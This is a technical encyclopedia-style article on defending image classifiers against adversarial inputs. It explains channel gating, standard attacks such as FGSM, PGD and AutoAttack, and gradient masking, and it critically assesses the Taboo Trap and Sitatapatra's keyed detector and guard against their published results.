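# Dynamic channel manipulation: changing a neural network's channels at inference time to resist adversarial inputs

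## Channels, adversarial inputs and what an attacker can see

Dynamic channel manipulation is a way to make image classifiers harder to fool by changing the strength of a neural network's channels, its internal feature maps, while the network is running. It is a defense against adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. The alterations are often too small for a person to see, and an image built to fool one network frequently fools others that do the same task. A network whose channels strengthen or weaken depending on the image, or at random, gives the attacker a less steady target. The phrase comes from *Sitatapatra* (2019), by Shumailov, Gao and colleagues. *Sitatapatra* presents a system that rescales channels using a secret key, alongside a "static" rule that only checks for abnormal values.

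Dynamic channel manipulation draws on two lines of research. In the first, researchers added channel gates to networks to reduce computation or improve accuracy, without considering attackers. In the second, researchers developed attacks on classifiers, and then ways to distinguish defences that work from those that only appear to.

### Channels and gates

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of number grids and outputs another stack. Each output grid, called a channel, comes from its own filter, a small pattern of weights that slides across the input and produces high values where the input matches the pattern. Each number in a channel is an activation. A layer with C filters outputs C channels, each H numbers high and W numbers wide. Most networks then apply ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero.

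Many channel methods start by boiling each channel $u_c$ down to a single number, its average over all positions:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{H W}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} u_c(i,j)$$

In a layer with 256 channels of 14 by 14, global average pooling averages each channel, turning 50,176 activations into 256 numbers. These numbers measure how strongly each feature appears in the image as a whole, but not where it appears.

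Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, fed those averages into a tiny two-layer network that outputs one gate per channel:

$$s = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z)\big), \qquad \tilde{u}_c = s_c\,u_c$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ maps each result to between 0 and 1, so the block can leave a channel almost unchanged or scale it nearly to zero. Adding these blocks to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, increased its arithmetic by 0.26% and brought its accuracy close to that of a network that needs nearly twice as much arithmetic. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) still starts from the same pooling and gating formulas.

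A soft gate of this kind saves no computation, because the layer computes every channel before scaling it. *Dynamic Channel Pruning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) presents feature boosting and suppression, which predicts each channel's importance before computing it. Gao, Zhao and colleagues had noticed that one channel of a trained ResNet-18 peaked above 5 on some photographs and at about 0.05 on others, so deleting it permanently would reduce accuracy on some images and keeping it would waste computation on the rest. Their method pools the previous layer's channels, predicts how much each channel in the next layer will matter, multiplies the top few by their predicted importance and skips the others. Skipping a channel saves computation in both its own layer and the next one, so running half the channels takes about a quarter of the arithmetic. The method reduced computation by a factor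 of 5 on VGG-16 and 2 on ResNet-18, with less than 0.6% lost in top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses). Four of the five authors later co-wrote *Sitatapatra*.

*Channel Gating Neural Networks* (Hua, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that works at a finer grain. A layer first computes each output activation from only a fraction of its input channels. If that partial sum passes a learned threshold, the layer adds the remaining channels; otherwise it keeps the partial result. Skipping channels this way preserves accuracy only because partial sums predict full ones fairly well. In ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.72 with a quarter of the channels. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, the method cut arithmetic by a factor of 2.7 to 8.0 with minimal loss of accuracy.

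The threshold makes this a hard gate, with a value of either 0 or 1. This makes the network hard to train, because training uses gradients, the slopes of the error with respect to each quantity in the network. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined. Hua and colleagues kept the step in the forward pass but computed gradients through a smooth S-shaped curve, a method attackers also use.

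*Dynamic Neural Networks* (2021), a survey by Han, Huang and colleagues, points out that scaling a convolution's output channels is mathematically the same as scaling the filters' weights. A gated network is therefore in effect a slightly different network for each image. But the attacker chooses the image, and so can influence the gates too. Gating methods designed for efficiency don't prevent an attacker who knows the gating formula from working back through it.

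### Small changes, large effects

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial input, an altered image that lies within a distance ε of a natural one and that the model gets wrong. Most work on images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. The common limit is 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't keep to such limits. They defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

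*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a network. Suppose a unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the sum rises by almost 1. The attack works because every shift raises the sum, whereas random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

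The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$, the network's measure of its own error, with respect to the pixels of image $x$ with true label $y$, and moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever it strays out:

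$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

PGD can lower accuracy far more than FGSM. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attacked ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional classifier that got every clean image right on a ten-class sample of ImageNet photographs. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, roughly three times the usual one, the model was 89.4% accurate under FGSM and 8.4% accurate under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made it look robust.

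PGD can miss adversarial inputs if the attacker picks a poor step size or loss function. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches by trial and error, with 5,000 tries per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack. It was below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the common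 standard for testing defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

### Three kinds of attacker

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works. If the defence uses randomness, this attacker knows the probabilities but not which random values will be drawn. A transfer attacker builds the adversarial input on a different model and hopes that it also fools the target. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of someone who can't experiment on a bank vault's security camera but can buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network. A query attacker has no copy of a model and can only send in images and see the outputs.

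An attack's success can depend heavily on what the attacker can see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist changes of up to 8 intensity levels per pixel value. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 50.0% under seven steps of white-box PGD. When the same seven steps were computed on a separately trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%. When they were computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images, it was 86.0%.

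In principle the white-box attacker is the strongest of the three, since someone with the weights can also ignore them and act as a query attacker. A defence that survived every white-box attack would therefore resist the other two attackers as well. In practice a white-box test runs one particular algorithm, usually PGD, and a defence that spoils gradients can beat PGD and still lose to Square Attack, which doesn't use them. Conversely, giving every camera a network with different internals may stop adversarial images transferred from another camera but do nothing against an attacker who has taken the target camera apart.

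### Real robustness and the appearance of it

Adversarial training is the plainest defence. For each batch of training images, run an attack against the network as it currently stands, then train on the altered images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between the network's weights $\theta$ and the change $\delta$ to the image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

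The attack used in adversarial training strongly affects how resistant the network becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM inputs and cut the error on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues found that, when larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way overfit to FGSM and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD made networks much more resistant, but compared with ordinary training it lowered one architecture's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and 20 steps of PGD still cut that to 45.8%.

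Other defences need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. For example, if a system flags unusually large activations, an adaptive attacker adds a penalty for large activations to the loss and searches for an image that fools the classifier without being flagged. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as nearly worthless, because existing attacks and their default settings were developed against existing defences and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as only a minimal test.

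When a defence only appears robust, the most common reason is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker but the adversarial inputs still exist. Croce and Hein found an example in a published CIFAR-10 model. Its output scores were so large that the computed probability of the correct class rounded to 1, which made nearly every entry of the gradient exactly zero and left PGD with almost nothing to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the model's answers, but it restored the gradients and exposed much of the apparent robustness as an artefact.

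In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The paper also describes signs of masked gradients, some of which can be checked without special tools. One is a query attack that does better than a white-box attack. Another is accuracy that stays above 0% when there is no limit on the change, since the attacker could then turn every picture into the same grey square.

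Two of their remedies bear directly on channels. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a layer drops a random fifth of its channels on each run, any single gradient is partly noise, so the attacker runs the image, say, thirty times and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ stands for one random draw. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps and other operations that have no useful slope. Faced with a hard 0-or-1 gate, the attacker runs the true gate forwards and pretends, only when computing gradients, that it was a smooth curve. This is what Hua and colleagues did to train their gates. Keeping the real operation in the forward pass turns out to be important: Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions made the attack far weaker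 or killed it.

### Sorting the defences

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows the method, and Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to classifiers. A defender may keep some values secret if they are easy to replace and nobody can work them out by querying the system. Random values drawn anew for each image meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

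The attacker's task depends on the channel defence. If the input determines the gates, the attacker has to backpropagate through them, using BPDA if they are hard. If the system redraws the gates on each run, EOT is the obvious tool. If part of the defence is secret, it matters whether the attacker has the particular copy being attacked. The fixed rule in the table is fixed instrumentation, a test added before deployment that treats every image alike and raises an alarm without changing any channel. Stochastic activation pruning, which drops activations at random, represents the random methods.

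| Defence | Does it depend on the input? | Is it redrawn at each run? | Is part of it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (Sitatapatra's detector) | No, the same test for every image | No | Yes, the constants in the test |
| Keyed guard (Sitatapatra) | Yes, through the channel averages | No, the key sets its constants once | Yes, the key |
| Input-computed gates (squeeze-and-excitation, feature boosting, channel gating) | Yes | No | No |
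| Random dropping (stochastic activation pruning) | Sometimes, if the odds follow the activations | Yes | Only the current draw |

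## Fixed instrumentation: a rule that watches channel activations

Sitatapatra's fixed rule grew out of an earlier defence called the Taboo Trap, which checks a network's channel values at inference without changing them. Adversarial images often push some activations far above their usual level. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) trained networks to keep their activations inside a chosen range on ordinary images, so that a value outside the range (a "taboo") suggests something is wrong with the input. In his slides *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, co-author Anderson (2021) compared this to teaching children beautiful manners, so that if they come home from school using words their mother doesn't like, she knows they've been exposed to something.

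### Setting the trap

The defender starts by profiling an ordinary trained network. For each training image and each layer, this means recording the largest activation in any channel at any position. The ceiling for layer $l$ is a chosen percentile of those maxima:

$$\alpha_l = \mathrm{Percentile}_p\big(m_{1,l},\, m_{2,l},\, \dots,\, m_{N,l}\big)$$

where $m_{n,l}$ is the largest activation that image $n$ produces in layer $l$. The defender then retrains the network with an extra term in the loss, which counts the activations $a$ that reach their layer's ceiling:

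$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{x,y,c} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{l,x,y,c} \ge \alpha_l\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes violations. Gradient descent can't minimize the formula as written, because a count, like a hard gate, has no useful gradient. According to the paper, training instead reduces the values that violate the rule, whose gradient is usable.

At inference, a single activation above its layer's ceiling is enough for the system to flag the image as adversarial.

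Training imposes the range on the network, and the ceiling can be very low. In one test it was the 1st percentile, a level that about 99% of the training images had exceeded before retraining. The retrained network still classified MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images.

Other monitors don't require retraining. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes one that records each neuron's minimum and maximum over the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes one that counts how many selected neurons fall outside their bounds and flags the input if the count passes a threshold. The Taboo Trap flags an input for a single violation, which would cause constant false alarms if training hadn't pushed clean images' activations inside the range.

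### What the alarm catches

Shumailov and colleagues tested the trap against FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary between classes as flat and moves the image towards the nearest wrong class. They reported the network's accuracy under each attack and the share of successful attacks that the trap flagged. The table lists the share of images that the network misclassified without an alarm, which matters most to a defender. This is the fraction of images misclassified multiplied by the fraction of those that went unflagged. M-CifarNet is a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.3 million weights.

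| Attack | ResNet-18: still correct | ResNet-18: successful attacks flagged | ResNet-18: wrong, no alarm | M-CifarNet: wrong, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 60% | 1% | 40% | 92% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 35% | 16% | 55% | 92% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 8% | 91% | 8% | 69% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 6% | 92% | 8% | 36% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07 | 1% | 94% | 6% | 21% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 26% | 5% | 70% | 97% |

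The usual limit of 8/255, about 0.03, falls between the top two rows, where the trap misses most successful attacks. The trap does well on ResNet-18 only when the changes are two or three times that size. DeepFool searches for small changes, and the trap rarely detects it. The paper reports false alarms below 1% throughout, but its results show 2% for clean images that the networks classified correctly.

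They concede that DeepFool can break the defence, as can PGD combined with a binary search. They respond that these attacks refine each image over many steps, whereas they designed the defence to stop attacks that need little computation, at scale on low-cost devices.

The trap needs less computation than MagNet, a detector that uses extra networks, or SafetyNet, which replaces the classifier's last layers. LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, needs 961,000 multiply-accumulate operations per image. MagNet adds 190,000 and SafetyNet adds 22 to 35 million, while the trap adds none because it only compares numbers. It caught 99% of FGSM images, about as many as the other two, but at ε = 0.8, which lets each pixel value change by 80% of its range. On DeepFool it caught 14%, against 82% to 92% for SafetyNet and 100% for MagNet. MagNet's result overstates its robustness, because DeepFool doesn't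 try to avoid detectors. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) notes that adaptive attacks get past MagNet.

### From a ceiling to a key

If every copy of a product has the same range, an attacker who works it out once can use it against all of them. The Taboo Trap therefore proposed giving copies different ranges. It cited the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that security should rely only on a secret key.

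They trained three versions of LeNet-5. The first had the percentile ceiling on every layer, the second allowed only values from 0 to 1 in its first layer, and the third allowed three separate bands (0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5) on all layers. All three caught at least 94% of FGSM images at ε = 0.4. The detection rates for PGD images were 94%, 92% and 61%, respectively, so the choice of range affects which attacks are detected. None caught more than 12% of DeepFool images.

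Sitatapatra turns the range into a formula. After each convolutional layer, its detector applies a polynomial to every activation in the output $x_l$:

$$f_k(x_l) = a_n x_l^{\,n} + a_{n-1} x_l^{\,n-1} + \dots + a_0$$

It then compares the result with a positive threshold $t$:

$$g_k(x_l) = f_k(x_l)\cdot\big(\mathrm{sign}(f_k(x_l) - t)\big)_+$$

The subscript plus stands for ReLU. The sign is +1 when the polynomial is above $t$ and −1 when it is below, so the second factor works as a switch. Above the threshold $g_k$ equals $f_k$, and below it $g_k$ is zero. Training on clean images adds the total over all activations and layers to the loss:

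$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert g_k(x_l) \rVert_1$$

The degree $n$, the coefficients and $t$ make up the detector's key. At inference, a positive $g_k$ indicates that the image may be adversarial.

For the published key $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$, an activation of 0.25 gives 5.875, which satisfies the inequality, so $g_k$ is zero. An activation of 0.3 gives 6.08, which violates it, so $g_k$ is 6.08. Gradient descent can't follow the jump at the threshold, but above it the penalty has a slope of $4x + 3$. This slope lets gradient descent lower the activation, which avoids the difficulty with the Taboo Trap's count.

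The check takes little compute because a polynomial can be evaluated in nested form. Written as $(2x + 3)x + 5$, the example polynomial takes two multiply-adds, plus one operation for the comparison. A check with a polynomial of degree $n$ takes $n + 1$ operations per activation. In a layer with 256 channels of 14 by 14, a second-degree key takes 150,528 operations. This adds 0.13% to the roughly 116 million operations of a convolution that produces those channels from 256 others with 3-by-3 filters. In the networks that Shumailov and colleagues measured, the detector added about 0.4% to the compute of ResNet-18 and 5.9% to that of the much smaller LeNet-5.

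### What the published keys allow

The Sitatapatra paper gives its keys as polynomials and doesn't convert them into ranges, but you can convert them by solving an inequality. For the key above, $2x^2 + 3x - 1 < 0$ holds for non-negative $x$ below $(-3 + \sqrt{17})/4$, or about 0.28. The negative solutions don't matter because ReLU outputs are never negative.

| Published key | Non-negative activations allowed |
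|---|---|
| $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$ | 0 to 0.28 |
| $2x^2 + 4x + 5 < 6$ | 0 to 0.22 |
| $0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$ | 0 to 10.9 |
| $x^2 - 22x + 120 < 10$ | 7.7 to 14.3 |

For three of the keys, the detector is a single ceiling on activations for each network. Different polynomials can share a ceiling ($4x^2 + 6x + 10 < 12$ is the same rule as the top row), so there are fewer distinct detectors than the number of possible coefficients suggests. The bottom row's allowed range excludes zero, which ReLU layers often output, so taken literally the rule would raise an alarm on almost every image. The paper doesn't comment on this.

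Shumailov and colleagues found that adversarial images built on the network with the $4x$ key worked almost as well on the network with the $3x$ key, but that the reverse was not true. They attributed the transfer to the two polynomials being too similar, which doesn't explain why it runs only one way. The calculated ranges may explain this, because the $3x$ key allows every activation that the $4x$ key allows. An image that fools the $4x$ network, which is confined to activations below 0.22, relies on values that the $3x$ network also uses. An image built on the $3x$ network may rely on values between 0.22 and 0.28, which the $4x$ network has learned not to produce.

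This is an inference from the arithmetic, and one of the paper's findings counts against it. If the nested ranges fully explained the results, images from the $4x$ network should rarely trigger the $3x$ network's detector, but the detector caught them more easily than images going the other way. The two networks also have different weights, so the same image produces different activations in each.

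Smaller permitted ranges made the networks harder to train but better at detecting attacks. On LeNet-5, the detector without Sitatapatra's guard flagged at most 6.5% of the images from any attack. But retraining with different keys did make the copies less alike. In one high-confidence attack, the target network kept 57.5 percentage points more accuracy than the network the attacker had used to build the images. For two networks without keys, the difference was 11.9 points.

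### The case for a fixed rule

The Taboo Trap and Sitatapatra's detector are both fixed instrumentation, and each applies one test to every image. The test doesn't alter activations, so the classifier gives the same answer with or without the detector. Training with the penalty changes the network's weights, but the network doesn't change once it is in use.

The best argument for such a rule is that people can check it. An engineer can read each layer's ceiling, see which activation crossed it, and measure false alarms by running clean images through the network. Because the detector doesn't change the classifier's computation, it can't make the classifier look more robust by obscuring its gradients. Such a simple rule is also easier to prove guarantees about. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* (2020) presents a version of the Taboo Trap that, under an assumption about the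 setting, is guaranteed to detect adversarial perturbations of certain sizes.

Anderson adds an economic argument for detection. Making a network robust reduces its performance, so if attacks are possible but rare and hard to scale, it may be cheaper to detect them and raise an alarm. This only helps if the system can respond usefully to the alarm. A car can hand control to its driver, but an unattended camera may have no fallback.

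The checks have to be repeated for each network. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that replacing a network may change both the number and the distribution of the activations that a detector reads. A ceiling of 0.28 is not meaningful for a network that wasn't trained to stay within it.

### An attacker who stays inside the range

A fixed range is also a fixed target. An attacker who knows the key can build an adaptive attack from the defender's own penalty:

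$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \mu\,\mathcal{R}(x+\delta)$$

where $\mu$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying inside the range. The defender lowered $\mathcal{R}$ by changing the weights, and the attacker lowers it by changing the image. The attacker also has a head start, because the clean image almost always satisfies the rule already.

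$\mu$ is hard to choose because if it's too large, the search produces images that are safely inside the range but still correctly classified. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste. To avoid it, each step of their attacks targets the classifier if it still gives the right answer and the detector otherwise. A refined version removes from each step the part that would affect the other target, so that progress against one doesn't undo progress against the other.

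They ran these attacks on four published detectors, two of which read activations. One, the defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plants weaknesses in a network and flags any image whose activations resemble the pattern those weaknesses produce. Its original evaluation had put the attacker's success rate at 2%. With the same 0.01 limit on changes to the image and a 5% false alarm rate, the new attack succeeded every time. Shan and colleagues, who designed the defence, had assumed that attackers could see the model but not the detector, and had reported that attacks tailored to their design weakened it. The other activation-based detector trains a second classifier on the network's internal values. The attacks beat it every time at a limit of 0.031, also with a 5% false alarm rate.

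The Taboo Trap wasn't among the four. The Taboo Trap and Sitatapatra papers test only attacks aimed at the classifier, so neither measures how hard it is to keep activations inside the range. The trap might be harder to evade than a detector that produces a single score, since every activation has to comply. But it already misses most successful small attacks that aren't designed to evade it. The distinction between attacks that need little compute and those that need a lot is also less clear now, since Bryniarski and colleagues needed only a few minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10.

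Keeping the range secret gives limited protection. Someone with the weights but not the detector could run clean images through the network and record the largest activation in each layer. Training has pushed those values below the ceiling, so the recorded maxima give a conservative estimate of it. The Taboo Trap paper anticipates that attackers will work out the rule by trying inputs, and proposes changing the key in response. A new key may protect other copies of the network, but not one whose key the attacker already has. Anderson adds that alarms built in during training don't help if the attacker can access the training process.

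More recent work tries to make the detector robust through training. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a separate verifier on adversarial images that fool the classifier, challenge the verifier and produce activations typical of the class they imitate. The verifier did much better under adaptive attack than detectors based on confidence or internal features. In ablations, most of the gain came from training against adaptive attacks, while the activation patterns mainly helped accuracy on clean images.

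## A keyed guard that rescales channels for each input

Sitatapatra's detector only monitors the channels, while its guard changes them, a process Shumailov and colleagues call dynamic channel manipulation. A guard sits after each convolutional layer and its detector, multiplies every channel by a gate that depends on the image, and passes the result to the next layer. A secret key makes the gates differ between copies of a network, so an image built to fool one copy is less likely to fool another. If such an image still gets through, the detector is meant to raise an alarm.

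### How the guard sets its gates

For the output $x_l$ of layer $l$, the guard computes

$$h(x_l) = x_l \cdot \big(\gamma_l \cdot \mathrm{pool}(x_l)\,\phi_l\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pool}(x_l)$ lists the average of each of the layer's $C$ channels, as in squeeze-and-excitation. The $C \times C$ matrix $\phi_l$ holds learned weights that let each channel's gate depend on the averages of all the others. The list $\gamma_l$ holds one constant between 0 and 1 for each channel. A random number generator seeded with the device's key draws these constants once. The dots mean entry-by-entry multiplication, so all the activations in a channel share one gate.

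Suppose a layer has three channels whose averages on one image are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Device A has $\gamma = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5)$ and device B has $\gamma = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5)$. If $\phi$ is the identity matrix, each channel's gate is its own average times its constant in $\gamma$. The table also shows a second image, with averages of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
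| First image: channel average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gate on device A | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gate on device B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Second image: channel average | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gate on device A | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gate on device B | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The gates change with the image, but $\gamma$ doesn't. If device A processes the first image again, it computes 0.45, 0.02 and 0.05 again. The computation isn't random, so an attacker who holds the device doesn't need expectation over transformation to average out noise.

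The same numbers show why an attack might not carry over from one device to another. Suppose an attacker can raise one channel's average by 0.1 on the first image. On device A, this raises the average output by 0.099 for channel 1 but only 0.005 for channel 2, so the attacker chooses channel 1. On device B, the same change to channel 1 adds only 0.022, less than a quarter as much, and an attacker who owned that device would have chosen channel 2.

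The example favours the defence because it gives both devices the same $\phi$. In Sitatapatra, each copy learns its own $\phi$, and $\gamma$ only appears multiplied by $\phi$. If device A learned a $\phi$ with 1/0.9, 1/0.1 and 1/0.5 on its diagonal, and device B learned one with 1/0.2, 1/0.8 and 1/0.5, the keys would cancel and the two devices would compute identical gates. A network can compute the same functions with any key that contains no zeros.

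So the key can only make copies differ by steering their training. Under plain gradient descent, a step changes the product of $\gamma$ and $\phi$ in proportion to $\gamma^2$, so a channel with a constant of 0.9 adapts its gate 81 times as fast as one with a constant of 0.1. Shumailov and colleagues write that $\gamma$ forces the fine-tuned models into different local minima, meaning different solutions to the same training problem. The formula better supports the weaker claim that $\gamma$ encourages different solutions, and experiments are needed to measure how different they are.

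### The guard and the detector compared

Both modules take their secret from the key, and both add little computation. They differ in almost everything else.

| | Detector (fixed rule) | Guard (dynamic) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes at inference | Nothing, it only raises an alarm | The strength of every channel |
| When it changes | Never, the test is the same for every image | With every new image |
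| Cost in a layer of 256 channels, 14 by 14 | 150,528 operations | 166,144 operations |
| What the attacker must learn | The permitted range of activations | The product of $\gamma$ and $\phi$, which comes with the weights |
| What a mistake costs | A false alarm | A wrong classification |

The guard's computation consists of averaging each channel, multiplying by the $C \times C$ matrix and rescaling every activation. With a second-degree key, the guard needs more computation than the detector in any layer with at least as many channels as positions per channel. LeNet-5 has few channels, and its guards take 7,660 operations per image, while its detectors take 28,160. ResNet-18 has many channels in its later layers, and its guards take 1.85 million operations, while its detectors take 0.15 million.

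The two modules together add 7.45% to the computation of LeNet-5 and 5.40% to that of ResNet-18. The paper reports 0.64% for M-CifarNet, but the operation counts printed beside that figure give 0.78%. These run-time increases are small. Shumailov and colleagues say the main burden is training, since every key needs its own training run.

The guard is harder to inspect than the detector because its gates are different for every image, so there is no ceiling to read. An engineer also can't simply switch it off, since the later layers were trained on rescaled channels.

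Finally, the guard is harder to keep secret than the detector. An attacker who copies the weights but not the detector still has to estimate the permitted range. The guard is part of the network's forward computation, so anyone who can run the network has it. Its formula contains only averages, sums and products, so it is smooth and an attacker can compute exact gradients through it.

### One captured device against another

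Shumailov and colleagues accept that someone with access to a protected device can use standard optimisation to build adversarial images for it, but they claim that these images won't work on a device with a different key. The attacker owns one device, the source, and wants to fool another, the target. Both have the same architecture and training data, which favours the attacker.

Shumailov and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on MNIST digits, and M-CifarNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every source model used the key $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$ and every target model used $0.1x^2 - x + 2 < 3$, each trained until false alarms on clean images fell below 1%. They chose the keys with the worst detection among those they tried, to show a lower bound. The keys' ranges are consistent with this, since the source's activations must stay below about 0.28, while the target's can reach about 10.9.

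Besides FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, they used the Carlini & Wagner (C&W) attack. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until a wrong class wins, and the attacker can require the wrong class to win with high confidence. The table shows some of the ResNet-18 results. Without an attack, the source's accuracy was 91.12% and the target's was 93.58%.

| Attack, built on the source | Largest pixel change (0 to 1 scale) | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Detected by target |
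|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 0.02 | 39.29% | 59.41% | 1.15% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 0.13 | 11.51% | 24.01% | 93.02% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0.05 | 7.43% | 60.94% | 0.29% |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 0.10 | 3.75% | 77.27% | 7.63% |
| C&W, learning rate 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.73% | 20.55% | 95.50% |
| C&W, high confidence, learning rate 0.5 | 0.38 | 3.05% | 15.70% | 98.60% |

After 50 steps of PGD, the source has very low accuracy, while the target classifies about three in five images correctly. Under C&W, the target classifies only a fifth correctly but flags almost all of them, so fewer than 5% of images are both misclassified and unflagged. An attacker without access to the source's internals does about as well. When Shumailov and colleagues replaced exact gradients with estimates made by changing the input slightly and observing the output, 50-step PGD left the source with 8.24% accuracy and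 the target with 63.07%.

### How far the numbers go

Shumailov and colleagues write that on ResNet-18 they detect above 95% of all adversarial samples, but their results reach 95% only for C&W, which changed some pixels by at least a quarter of the full range. Under PGD, the target flagged 0.29% of images, no more than the false-alarm rate allowed on clean images. Many PGD images get past both modules because they are subtle enough to keep activations in range, and about 39% are misclassified without an alarm. About 6% of clean images were misclassified without any attack, so one captured device is enough to cause undetected errors on roughly another third of the test set.

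It is also unclear how much of the surviving 61% is due to the key. Shumailov and colleagues ran a baseline with two ordinary networks trained from different starting points, but it doesn't include PGD. For the attacks that appear in both sets of results, the gains are mixed. Under FGSM at ε = 0.02, the target's accuracy on ResNet-18 is 59.41% with the defence and 50.16% without it, and on M-CifarNet it is 38.64% with and 24.22% without. Under C&W on ResNet-18, it is 20.55% with and 15.00% without, so most of the protection there comes from the detector.

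The defence gets both its best and its oddest result against DeepFool. On M-CifarNet it raises the target's accuracy from 27.34% to 76.25%, even though the images from the defended source carry larger changes. On ResNet-18 the target's accuracy is lower with the defence (77.27%) than without it (88.20%), but the attacks aren't equally strong, because DeepFool needed changes of up to 0.10 to fool the defended source and only 0.02 to fool the ordinary one. Accuracy without the defence is as high as 88.20% because DeepFool stops almost as soon as an image crosses into another class, so its images barely fool the source and often fail on any other network, with or without a key.

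The results don't show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. For all three networks, the reported accuracy on clean images is identical to two decimal places with and without the defence. Retraining a network with guards and an activation penalty would almost certainly change at least a few answers, so one set of figures was probably carried over from the other.

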